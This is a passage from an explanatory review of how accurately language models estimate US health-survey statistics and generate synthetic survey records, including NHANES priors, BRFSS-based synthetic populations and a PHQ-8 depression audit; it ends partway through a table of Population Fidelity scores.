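4. Keep the group only if this average differs from the overall average by at least 5%, and by more than its standard error.
5. Describe the statistic to the model and ask for a prior, meaning a best estimate with a stated uncertainty.

Fourteen of the NHANES statistics describe the whole population, with no conditions, and there are 20 each with one, two and three conditions. The whole-population figures, and some with one condition, may well appear in training text. Renda and colleagues accept that their method reduces this problem but does not remove it.

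The fourth step ensures that a model can't do well by giving every group the overall average. It also keeps some differences that are due to chance. Suppose average cholesterol is 190 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), both overall and in a certain group, and individuals have a standard deviation of 40. The average of a sample of 30 people from the group would still differ from 190 by 5% or more about 19% of the time. A model that answered 190 would then lose marks even though 190 is the group's true average. With 100 people, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

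### Measuring a prior in observations

Renda and colleagues judge an estimate by comparing it with one based on five random members of the same group. The error ratio is the model's average error divided by the average error of the five-person estimate. In the cholesterol example, the five-person estimate is off by about 14 mg/dL on average. A model that answers 180 is off by 10, so its error ratio is 0.70. An estimate based on thirty people would be more accurate than the model's, with an average error of about 6.

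The error ratio ignores the model's stated uncertainty, which the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes into account. If F(x) is the probability that the model gives to the true value being x or less, and y is the true value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is low when the model puts most of its probability close to the true value. For a single figure with no uncertainty, it equals the ordinary error. Dividing it by the average score of the five-person estimate gives the CRPS ratio. Here are four priors for a group whose true average is 190:

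| Best estimate | Standard deviation | CRPS | CRPS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.93 |
| 180 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 180 | 40 | 10.3 | 1.02 |
| 190 | 40 | 9.3 | 0.93 |

The second prior does best because its uncertainty matches its error. It even beats the fourth, which is centred on exactly the right value but is very wide.

As printed, both ratios average the errors over all the statistics in a dataset before dividing, so variables with large numerical values dominate. An error of 10 mg/dL in cholesterol counts 100 times as much as an error of 0.1 in a proportion, although 0.1 is 10 percentage points. The win rate, the share of statistics on which the model's estimate is closer than the sample's, avoids this problem.

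### Results on NHANES

Renda and colleagues give win rates for OpenAI's o4-mini (2025):

| | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior beats the sample | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| Prior plus sample beats the sample alone | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

By this count, a prior from o4-mini was about as informative as data from 10 to 20 people. Renda and colleagues give a lower overall figure of about five observations, partly because o4-mini was more accurate than a sample of five job advertisements in only 37.0% of cases.

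An estimate from five people is also easy to beat when a condition is rare. The estimate starts from a flat prior, so if none of the five has the condition, it puts the share at 1/7, or 14.3%. When the true share is 10%, the estimate is off by an average of 11.4 points. A model that answered 0% would be off by 10 points and count as better than the five-person sample.

A model can also have a high win rate but a larger average error than the sample. If the sample is off by 10 on each of four statistics and the model is off by 5, 5, 5 and 40, the model wins on three of the four but has an error ratio of 1.4. Across the three datasets, most models' average errors were no smaller than those of estimates from five observations.

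On the CRPS ratio, no model matched five people on NHANES:

| Model | CRPS ratio on NHANES |
|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | 1.17 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 2.76 |

Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of 19.17, but it misread the units, so its result shows little about its knowledge of health. In the conference version, Renda and colleagues report that all the models tended to overestimate. On NHANES, a little over 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates, compared with about 95% for a calibrated normal distribution. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the prior made little difference.

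### The missing survey weights

The printed algorithm averages the matching rows without using survey weights. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that omitting the weights makes diseases look more common in NHANES than they are in the population. In the 2015–2016 survey, it raised the estimated prevalence of high blood pressure by almost 4 percentage points.

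Using unweighted data as the benchmark puts the models at a disadvantage. The five or thirty people in the comparison come from the same rows as the "correct" answer, so a large enough sample will always approach it. A model that gives the true figure for US adults can be several points away from that answer. The bias should be smaller for groups defined by age or race, since the weights vary less within them. Recalculating the 74 statistics with weights would show how much the bias affects the results.

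### Combining a prior with data

A model's prior can improve an estimate from a sample even when the prior alone is less accurate than the sample. In the cholesterol example, suppose the prior is 180 with a standard deviation of 10, and a sample of five people averages 205 with a standard error of 18. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives 186, which is closer to the true 190 than either figure. In the NHANES results above, adding o4-mini's prior improved the estimate from five people in 70.4% of cases. With thirty people, it improved the estimate about as often as it made it worse.

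Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, got mixed results with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked the models for priors on regression coefficients, which describe how much an outcome, such as a house price, changes with each characteristic. Compared with the best standard method that used no language model, the priors clearly helped on one of four main benchmarks, helped slightly on two and hurt on one. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four.

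As in the diabetes and blood pressure example, much of the error arose because the models tended to give each characteristic's effect on its own instead of its effect with the others held fixed. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors in repeated answers were strongly correlated (0.92 to 0.99). A researcher who treated the 20 answers as independent would be far too confident in the result.

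### Newer models on similar questions

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (all 2025). A hundred of the questions asked for statistics calculated from the raw data of the 2017–2018 NHANES. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval.

The intervals were much too narrow. Across the four datasets, they contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same problem outside survey data, where models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Hobor and colleagues could correct the survey intervals by widening them, but they needed some questions with known answers to do so.

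The estimates depended more on the model than on its reasoning effort. Across all the datasets, the median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 91% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the NHANES questions about percentages, the models' estimates were closer to the true value than a fixed guess of 50% in only 60.9% of cases. Their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

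For conditions that affect fewer than 20% of people, the models beat the fixed guess 97.5% of the time. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that always answered 18% would beat the fixed guess whenever the true share was below 34%. For conditions that affect more than 50% of people, the models beat it 57.8% of the time. The models' tendency to guess low is the opposite of what Renda and colleagues found. The two benchmarks contain different mixtures of averages and percentages, so both tendencies could be real.

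In a small follow-up test, web search made the NHANES estimates worse more often than it improved them. Search cannot find a figure that nobody has published, and it may return a figure for a different group instead.

### Building a combination from simpler estimates

A language model can estimate how common a combination is by working in steps. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a method called BRANCH, which estimates how many people match the personal details in a text. The model puts the details in order, decides which depend on which, and estimates a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the population size gives the expected number of matches.

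Dependencies between characteristics can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose 2% of a city's million residents are nurses and 1% are pregnant. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate of 200 pregnant nurses. But most nurses are women of working age, so the share of nurses who are pregnant might be 3%, which would give 600.

The method therefore relies on good conditional estimates, and a model that estimates the overall share accurately can still be badly wrong about a subgroup. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer, on opinion and finance questions from Pew surveys of 2017 to 2021. Jev estimated that 61.3% of people see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, close to the survey's 63.3%. Among women who said they had traditional values, it estimated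 19.7%, while the survey found 62.4%. Jev apparently treated "traditional" as a much stronger predictor of this opinion than the respondents' answers justified.

Wu and Xiao also checked whether the conditional estimates were consistent. For a given answer to a first question, the probability of having both credit-card debt and a car loan should be the same whether the model estimates the debt first or the loan first. Reversing the order changed the results in both of the three-question cases they tested. A method like BRANCH, in which the model chooses the order, could have the same problem.

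### Predicting individual outcomes

Researchers can also test inference by giving a model one person's characteristics and asking about an outcome. Cruz and colleagues did this for income in 2024, testing 17 models on 160,000 people, each described by ten census characteristics. The results below cover some of these models and two statistical models trained on census data. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and ranking is the share of pairs in which the higher earner got the higher probability.

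| | Calibration error, answer letters | Ranking, answer letters | Calibration error, written probability | Ranking, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 points | 85% | 5 points | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 20 | 86% | 27 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 27 | 86% | 25 | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 17 | 85% | 13 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 21 | 85% | 11 | 84% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 24 | 76% | 15 | 80% |
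| Gemma 7B, tuned | 61 | 84% | 33 | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 79% | – | – |
| Boosted decision trees | 0 | 90% | – | – |

As the first section described, the probabilities that base models assigned to answer letters overstated the uncertainty, while those from tuned models understated it. This difference remained even when the prompt contained little information. A person's race and place of birth are not enough to predict income with much confidence, yet the tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B still produced widely spread probabilities when given only those two characteristics. Across prompts with different numbers of characteristics, the standard deviation of its probabilities was 16 to 41 points, compared with 2 to 6 for the base version.

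Models that ranked people well on income did not do so on every outcome. In predicting whether a person had recently moved house, the models ranked at most 58% of pairs correctly with answer letters, compared with 61% for logistic regression. Calibration could also differ by race. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities 17 points lower on average than it gave Asian people. Most of the other models had smaller differences.

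### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The tuned Gemma 7B ranked 84% of pairs correctly even though its probabilities were off by 61 points, because it gave nearly everyone a high chance of a high income. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four groups of 100 people have different rates of diabetes, and a model estimates each person's risk from their group:

| Group | True rate | Model's estimate |
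|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 80% |

The model puts the groups in the right order, so it ranks people exactly as well as the true rates do. In pairs of one person with diabetes and one without, both give the person with diabetes the higher risk 72% of the time, counting ties as half. But the model's estimates are 44.5 percentage points too high on average. A clinic with 100 blood tests to offer could use the model to choose group D, but the model would put the risk of a patient in group A at 30% when it is 2%.

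Real health surveys show the same split. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 31 datasets, three of them from the BRFSS telephone survey. Each cell gives the ranking first and then the calibration error in points:

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Mistral 7B (2023) |
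|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 82%, 9 | 65%, 15 | 71%, 7 | 78%, 18 |
| High blood pressure, age 50 and over | 75%, 30 | 72%, 46 | 71%, 16 | 67%, 9 |
| High cholesterol | 71%, 38 | 70%, 42 | 68%, 17 | 70%, 8 |

GPT-4o ranked people best on all three conditions, but Mistral 7B had the smallest calibration errors on blood pressure and cholesterol. Across the datasets, Ren and colleagues found that a model's probabilities were often consistently too high or consistently too low. Cruz and colleagues instead described a pattern of extreme answers.

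Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns in the same datasets, for 316 tasks in total. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in ranking scores, and differences between questions within the same dataset accounted for the rest. A model that predicts diabetes accurately in a survey may therefore still predict blood pressure poorly in the same survey.

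If a model ranks people correctly by risk, a researcher can use data on known outcomes to correct the size of its estimates. In *MedJev* (2026), a model put hospital patients' risk of dying in hospital at 31.2% on average, but only 2.6% of them died. Recalibrating the model with such data cut the calibration error from 28.6 percentage points to 0.7. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own risk doesn't have the data to make this correction.

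## Synthetic survey samples compared with federal health surveys

Some researchers ask a language model for complete survey records instead of single estimates. Each record describes an invented person by characteristics such as age, income, smoking status and whether they have been diagnosed with diabetes. A few thousand of these records could replace microdata where no survey exists, for example in a simulation of how an infection spreads through a county.

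### Shares, spread and relations

Suppose a survey of 1,000 adults finds 100 with diabetes and 400 with obesity, including 60 who have both. Three models then generate 1,000 records each:

| | Diabetes | Obesity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Model A | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| Model B | 100 | 400 | 95 |
| Model C | 200 | 400 | 120 |

Model A has both totals right, but in its records people with diabetes are no more likely than anyone else to have obesity. Model B exaggerates the link between the two conditions, with obesity in 95 of the 100 people with diabetes. Model C has twice as many people with diabetes as it should, but the correct share of them, 60%, have obesity. Only Model C would fail a check of the totals, even though its records give the most accurate share of people with diabetes who also have obesity.

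A synthetic sample can match the true average and still get the spread of values wrong. If a model gave all 1,000 people a body mass index between 28 and 29.9, the average could be correct, but nobody in the sample would have obesity, which starts at 30.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared four models' answers with Eurobarometer survey data on attitudes to AI. Claude best matched individual respondents' answers, but other models sometimes better matched the spread of answers across the whole sample. A model could also produce a wide spread of answers and still get the average badly wrong.

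A synthetic sample can match a survey's results on every question without its respondents resembling real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, one on values and one on politics. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar synthetic one, using all 100 answers. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances among the real respondents. A result of 1 means the synthetic sample covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage.

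The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the values survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the politics survey. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real shares did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, even though it ignored relations between questions. The program had an advantage because it took those shares from the survey. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real shares too, the scores improved to 1.13 to 1.15 and 1.18 to 1.23, but did not reach 1. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, did not reach 1 either.

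### Records for Colorado and Mississippi

Anderson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025) generate records for adults in Colorado and Mississippi, and compared the records with the 2023 BRFSS telephone survey. The prompt listed 14 survey variables and their answer codes. It contained no example records or target percentages, but included instructions to use knowledge of BRFSS and to make both the percentages and the relations between variables realistic.

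Each model produced 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, in batches of 75. Larger batches tended to stop partway through or come back in the wrong format. Anderson and colleagues discarded any record with an invalid code instead of repairing it, to avoid adding errors of their own.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the generated and real shares, where 0 is a perfect match. Averaged over both models and states, the divergence ranged from close to 0 for sex to 0.129 for health insurance.

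GPT-4.1's result for exercise in Colorado was 0.017. If 75% of the state's adults exercised, an estimate of 87% would give that value.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave too many people employer insurance, while GPT-4.1 put too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, especially in Mississippi. Both generated too few uninsured people, and GPT-4.1 generated none. GPT-4.1 also did badly on insurance in the benchmark of Plečko and colleagues, which used different questions and a different survey, so the weakness probably isn't specific to this prompt.

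Adults in Colorado have more education, higher incomes and better health than those in Mississippi, exercise more and have a lower body mass index. The models' generated records generally showed these differences in the right direction, though they slightly exaggerated Colorado's good health. Both models were less accurate for Mississippi, where the average divergence was 0.046 for GPT-4.1 and 0.031 for Gemini, compared with 0.022 and 0.026 for Colorado.

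### Refitting the records to census totals

Anderson and colleagues next used the records to build a synthetic population for every census tract, a small area that usually has a few thousand residents. Their method, iterative proportional fitting, changes how many people each record represents. A program first scales the records so that the tract's age totals match the census, then does the same for sex, race, income and education in turn. Each step changes the totals matched earlier, so the program repeats the cycle until all of them are close to the census figures. Each record keeps its health answers throughout.

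This corrects the mix of people but not the rate of illness within each group, and can therefore make a good figure worse. In an invented tract, 70% of adults are under 60 and 30% are older, and poor health affects 10% of the younger group and 40% of the older:

| | Younger adults | Poor health, younger | Poor health, older | Poor health, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 70% | 10% | 40% | 19% |
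| Generated records | 50% | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| After refitting | 70% | 8% | 30% | 14.6% |

The generated records have too many older people, which raises the overall rate of illness, and too little illness in each group, which lowers it. These errors cancel in the overall rate until the refitting removes one of them.

The real results were mixed too. The table gives the average divergence from BRFSS over both states, and over both models where records were generated. The last column shows what happened when Anderson and colleagues refitted the real BRFSS records in the same way:

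| Variable | Generated records | Generated, refitted | Real, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| Exercise | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Age | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Body mass index | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| General health | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Education | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Depression | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Race | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
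| Smoking | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Income | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Heart disease | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Insurance | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.002 |

Refitting considerably improved the estimates for diabetes, heart disease and smoking, but doubled the error for body mass index. Insurance estimates stayed poor. Refitting can multiply the uninsured records in a sample, but GPT-4.1's sample had none.

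After the refitting, the generated records were closer to BRFSS than the real ones on education and flu vaccination. This is little evidence in the models' favour, because the real records had matched BRFSS until the refitting moved them away. One possible reason for the shift in education is that the census and BRFSS have different figures for education levels in the two states.

The tract populations also provide an indirect test of the relations between variables. All tracts in a state draw on the same records, so they can differ only through their mix of age, sex, race, income and education. If the records link poor health to the wrong kinds of people, the wrong tracts will look unhealthy. These are the correlations between the synthetic tracts and outside estimates, where 1 is perfect agreement on which tracts are higher and 0 is none:

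| | Real records | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health, Colorado | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Fair or poor health, Mississippi | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Health insurance, Colorado | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Health insurance, Mississippi | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The generated records identified the less healthy tracts about as well as real records did, although in Colorado they understated how many people were in fair or poor health. They were of little use for estimating insurance coverage. The health result is weaker than it looks because the outside estimates used for comparison came from CDC's statistical model of the 2023 BRFSS data, not from direct measurements in each tract.

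### Exaggerated links between health measures

*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) directly compared the relations between variables, which Anderson and colleagues did not do. It used five measures from the 2017–2018 NHANES: income relative to the poverty line, body mass index, self-rated health, depression score and minutes spent sitting each day. Qwen3.8-27B (2026) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) were given the sex, age band, race, education and marital status of real participants, with three complete records as examples. The models then generated the five measures for either one person or ten people per request.

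| | Average strength of correlation | Average error in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.16 | – |
| Assuming no correlations at all | 0 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, one person per request | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, ten per request | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama, one person per request | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Llama, ten per request | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Both models usually got the direction of a relationship right but made it far too strong. Assuming that the five measures were unrelated would have been more accurate. In these records, heavy people would also be poor, inactive, unwell and depressed much more consistently than real heavy people are.

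Generating ten people at once made the problem worse because the model's earlier answers influenced its later ones. Robinson showed this by supplying nine people with their answers filled in and asking for a tenth. In one version, heavier people sat for longer. In the other, the same weights and sitting times were re-paired so that heavier people sat for less time. Over many repetitions with Qwen, the correlation between weight and sitting time among the tenth people was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second.

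Larger batches did bring the distribution of each measure closer to NHANES. A researcher who checked only those distributions would therefore choose batches of ten and get less accurate relations between measures. Anderson and colleagues used batches of 75. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to batch size as Qwen and Llama did, but the good match on exercise or age is no evidence that their records avoid the problem.

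### Other behavioural surveys

In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), Zhao, Yuan and colleagues test models on a wider range of subjects using LLM-S³, a benchmark they built from 11 public datasets. It covers elections, work, household energy, travel, social media use, and music and mental health. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. They either filled in missing answers for real respondents or generated whole datasets.

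GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted 86% of the missing multiple-choice answers in the energy survey but 22% in a survey of employees, where guessing among five options would get 20%. Zhao and colleagues examined the employee survey more closely with Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted job satisfaction correctly 33.5% of the time and stress 16.7% of the time. Since 59.7% of employees reported the lowest level of stress, always predicting that level would have been right more than three times as often as the model. The model probably did poorly on stress because age, sex and job level are very weak predictors of it.

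The Llama models failed to return usable records 15% to 58% of the time when generating whole datasets. Supplying true population totals in the prompt improved GPT-4 Turbo's scores on all four datasets tested, by 0.3% to 9%. Zhao and colleagues caution that their scores measure only statistical similarity. Their health data come from public questionnaires about music, habits and mental health, not from federal health surveys.

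### Simulated depression scores

The Patient Health Questionnaire-8 (PHQ-8) is the NHANES depression questionnaire described earlier. It scores eight symptoms from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum total of 24. The symptoms are loss of interest, low mood, feelings of worthlessness, unusually slow or restless movement, and problems with sleep, energy, appetite and concentration. A total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for considering treatment, but this is a screening result and does not by itself show that someone has depression.

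Keough asked four low-cost models to fill it in: GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024), and Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 (both 2025). Keough described 120 kinds of people to the models, covering every combination of five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels, and single or married. Each description had two versions, one worded like a clinician's intake form and the other like a person's account of themselves. The models were told to give symptoms that were statistically likely for such a person in the US population. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses.

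The correct answers were weighted NHANES averages from 2005 to 2018. Half the descriptions were of transgender people. They make up less than 1% of adults and NHANES does not identify them, so Keough compared only the other half with the survey.

The scores were too high in every group:

| Group | NHANES average | Excess in simulated scores |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 3.77 |
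| Hispanic | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 2.75 |

The excess of 2.8 to 5.5 points is large on this scale. In NHANES most adults have few symptoms or none, whereas most of the simulated people have mild depression:

| PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated responses |
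|---|---|---|
| 0–4, minimal | 77% | 27% |
| 5–9, mild | 15% | 55% |
| 10–19, moderate or moderately severe | 7% | 18% |
| 20–24, severe | 0.6% | 0% |

The treatment threshold was reached in 18.2% of the simulated responses, compared with 7.5% of adults. A clinic that used these responses to plan its staffing would expect about two and a half times as many patients as it should. None of the 14,400 responses was in the severe range, although about one adult in 170 scores there. A screening tool developed on such data would therefore be built without any examples of the people who most need treatment. In the full set of 28,800 responses, the models produced only 16 severe scores, all for transgender people.

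DeepSeek-V3's average score was 4.8 points too high, one of the largest errors, yet 9.4% of its responses reached the threshold, fairly close to the true 7.5%. This happened because 87% of its responses fell between 5 and 9, a range that indicates mild depression but is below the threshold. The model could therefore look accurate if only the share reaching the threshold were reported.

Replies to the same description also varied between runs. When a clinician-style request was repeated word for word, the two scores fell in different severity bands 35% of the time, and more than half of those differences crossed the treatment threshold.

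### Race and income in the depression audit

The models did not reproduce the real differences between racial groups. To isolate race, Keough compared simulated people who were identical in everything else:

| Difference in average score | NHANES | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.330 | −0.131 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.243 | −0.034 |
| Asian minus White | −0.755 | −1.074 |
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

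The simulated gaps for Black and Hispanic people were too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who used these records to check whether depression differs between Black and White adults would wrongly conclude that it does not.

The average in the first row combines models that disagree on the direction of the gap. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave Black people scores about 0.2 points higher than those of White people, which is the right direction but too small a gap. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 gave them scores 0.4 and 0.6 points lower, so no single correction would suit all four models.

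The larger gap for Asian people is less certain. NHANES data on Asian adults start only in 2011, and using the same years for White adults raises the real gap to 0.840 points. The remaining exaggeration, about 28%, could be due to chance.

The simulated income gap was more than twice the real one, the opposite of the problem with race. The excess was larger at the lower end of the scale. Between low and middle incomes, the simulated gap was 3.46 points and the real gap was 1.13. Between middle and high incomes, the simulated gap was 1.29 points and the real gap was 0.89. Dividing every simulated difference by the same number would therefore not correct both gaps.

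Part of the income result comes from the wording of the low-income descriptions, which also said that the person was on Medicaid. People can qualify for Medicaid through disability, which often goes with depression. Adults in NHANES who earned under $35,000 and had Medicaid scored 5.52 on average, compared with 4.25 for all adults earning under $35,000. If 5.52 is used as the benchmark, the models overestimated low-income people's scores by 4.21 points instead of 5.48, and the real gap between low and high incomes widens to about 3.3 points. The models still exaggerated the gap, but by less than the table shows.

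### Links between symptoms

Two people can both score 8 with different symptoms, one sleeping badly and the other feeling worthless. Keough therefore calculated how strongly the two symptoms in each of the 28 possible pairs were associated within each simulated group.

The links differed most by income. The total difference between low- and high-income people was equivalent to shifting all 28 correlations by about 0.11, compared with about 0.03 for a high result from chance alone. The differences between transgender and cisgender people were also clear, while those between racial groups were barely larger than chance would produce. The correlation between tiredness and worthlessness shifted most with income, from −0.23 in the low-income group to −0.03 in the high-income group. Keough picked out this pair because it had the largest shift, so the exact size of the shift is unreliable.

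These figures compare simulated groups with one another. To compare them with real people, Keough fitted a simple statistical model to both, in which one underlying level of depression drives all eight symptoms. The model reproduced the correlations in NHANES with a typical error of 0.042. For the simulated groups, the error was 0.093 to 0.125 when the four language models' responses were combined. When the language models were analysed separately, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 mostly met the usual limit of 0.08, and the other two never did.

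Subtracting 5.48 points from every low-income person's total would correct the group's average but leave these links unchanged. A researcher studying which symptoms occur together would still be analysing a pattern the models produced.

### Limits of the depression audit

Some of the excess may come from using NHANES as the comparison. The prompt described a clinical simulation, and people who see a doctor tend to have more symptoms than people surveyed at random. Keough estimated from published figures that primary-care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6. The simulated average of 7.0 is 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than theirs, compared with 4.0 points higher than the NHANES average. A US internet panel with no clinical setting averaged about 6.4, which is even closer to the simulated average, but its members were volunteers, and such panels tend to report more depression than random samples.

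The effect of interviews on NHANES scores, described earlier, may also account for part of the excess. Participants in these years answered an interviewer's questions, whereas the models' responses were more like answers on a written form.

These problems affect comparisons between groups less. If interviews lower everyone's score by half a point, the gap between Black and White adults stays the same. But interviews would distort the gap if they affected one group more than another, which the audit could not check.

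Keough warns against comparing the spread of the model's scores with the population's. Each request gave four facts about a person, and the model answered the same request 30 times. Thirty real people who share those four facts would still differ in their health, work, families and past, and most of the real variation in depression comes from such differences. The request included none of this information and did not tell the model to invent 30 different people. A model that gave the typical score for each description would produce no severe cases even if all its averages were right. The missing severe cases are therefore a serious fault in the generated data but only weak evidence about what information the models contain on severe depression. A fairer test would request a varied group of people with the same four characteristics.

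The models were also chosen for their low cost, since someone generating thousands of records would probably use cheap models. The results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### Plausible people in an implausible population

Individually, the simulated patients mostly made sense. The standard psychiatric definition of major depression requires either low mood or loss of interest. Keough found that 97.3% of the 9,590 responses with a total score of 10 or more had a score of 2 or 3 on at least one of those two symptoms. About 90% would have done so if the same model had filled in each symptom separately, keeping the total the same. Overall, the models did better than chance, though the test was easy and GLM-4.7 did not. No clinicians reviewed the responses.

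A check of this kind can find a contradiction within a record, but it can't detect that there are too many records of one type. A 40-year-old man who sleeps badly, feels low on several days a week and scores 8 is believable, but a sample in which 55 of every 100 records resemble his is wrong. GPT-4.1's missing uninsured people are just as hard to notice, because it isn't odd for any one adult in Colorado to have health insurance.

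## Errors in the differences between groups

A model can match a survey's figure for the whole population and still misjudge the groups within it. Suppose an illness affects 10% of younger adults, 20% of middle-aged adults and 30% of older adults, and the three groups are the same size. Four models estimate these shares:

| | Younger | Middle-aged | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
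| Model A | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Model B | 15% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Model C | 5% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Model D | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Model A's estimates are 5 points too high for every group (a shared offset), so the differences between groups are exactly right. Model B makes the differences too small, and Model C makes them too large. Model D has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups.

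The total is correct for Models B, C and D but wrong for Model A. However, a model with a shared offset can still get the total right if it also generates the wrong mix of people. If 60% of Model A's synthetic sample were younger adults, 30% middle-aged and 10% older, its total would be the correct one, 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.1 × 35 = 20%.

Some of these errors do more harm than others. Subtracting 5 points from each of Model A's estimates would fully correct them. Someone who relied on Model B would think older adults were less than twice as likely to be ill as younger ones, when they are three times as likely. A screening programme planned with Model D would target middle-aged adults instead of older ones.

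Several of these errors can occur together. In Keough's depression audit, the simulated scores of men and women were both about 4 points too high, so the gap between them was nearly right (0.84 points, against 0.94 in the survey). But the models exaggerated the income gap, and the gap between Black and White adults disappeared.

### The Population Fidelity measures

Da Silva and colleagues designed their Population Fidelity score to separate such errors. It uses the earth mover's distance, written here as d, which on a yes-or-no question is simply the difference between two shares. For n groups, with sᵢ as the survey's distribution of answers in group i and mᵢ as the model's, the score has three parts:

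- Accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ d(sᵢ, mᵢ). This is 1 minus the average error per group.
- Adaptability = min(A, 1/A), where A is the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers, divided by the same median in the survey. An A below 1 means compression, and an A above 1 means exaggeration.
- Structure = max(0, ρ), where ρ is the rank correlation between the survey's distances and the model's over all pairs of groups. It is 1 if the pairs that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model.

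The combined score is the cube root of the three parts multiplied together, so a zero on any part makes the score zero. Da Silva and colleagues also report centre alignment, which is not part of the combined score. It is 1 minus the distance between the average of the survey's groups and the average of the model's groups.

Here are the results for the four invented models, and for a Model E that answers 30%, 20% and 10%, the exact reverse of the survey:

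| | Accuracy | A | Adaptability | Structure | Combined | Centre alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, shared offset | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Model B, compression | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Model C, exaggeration | 0.97 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
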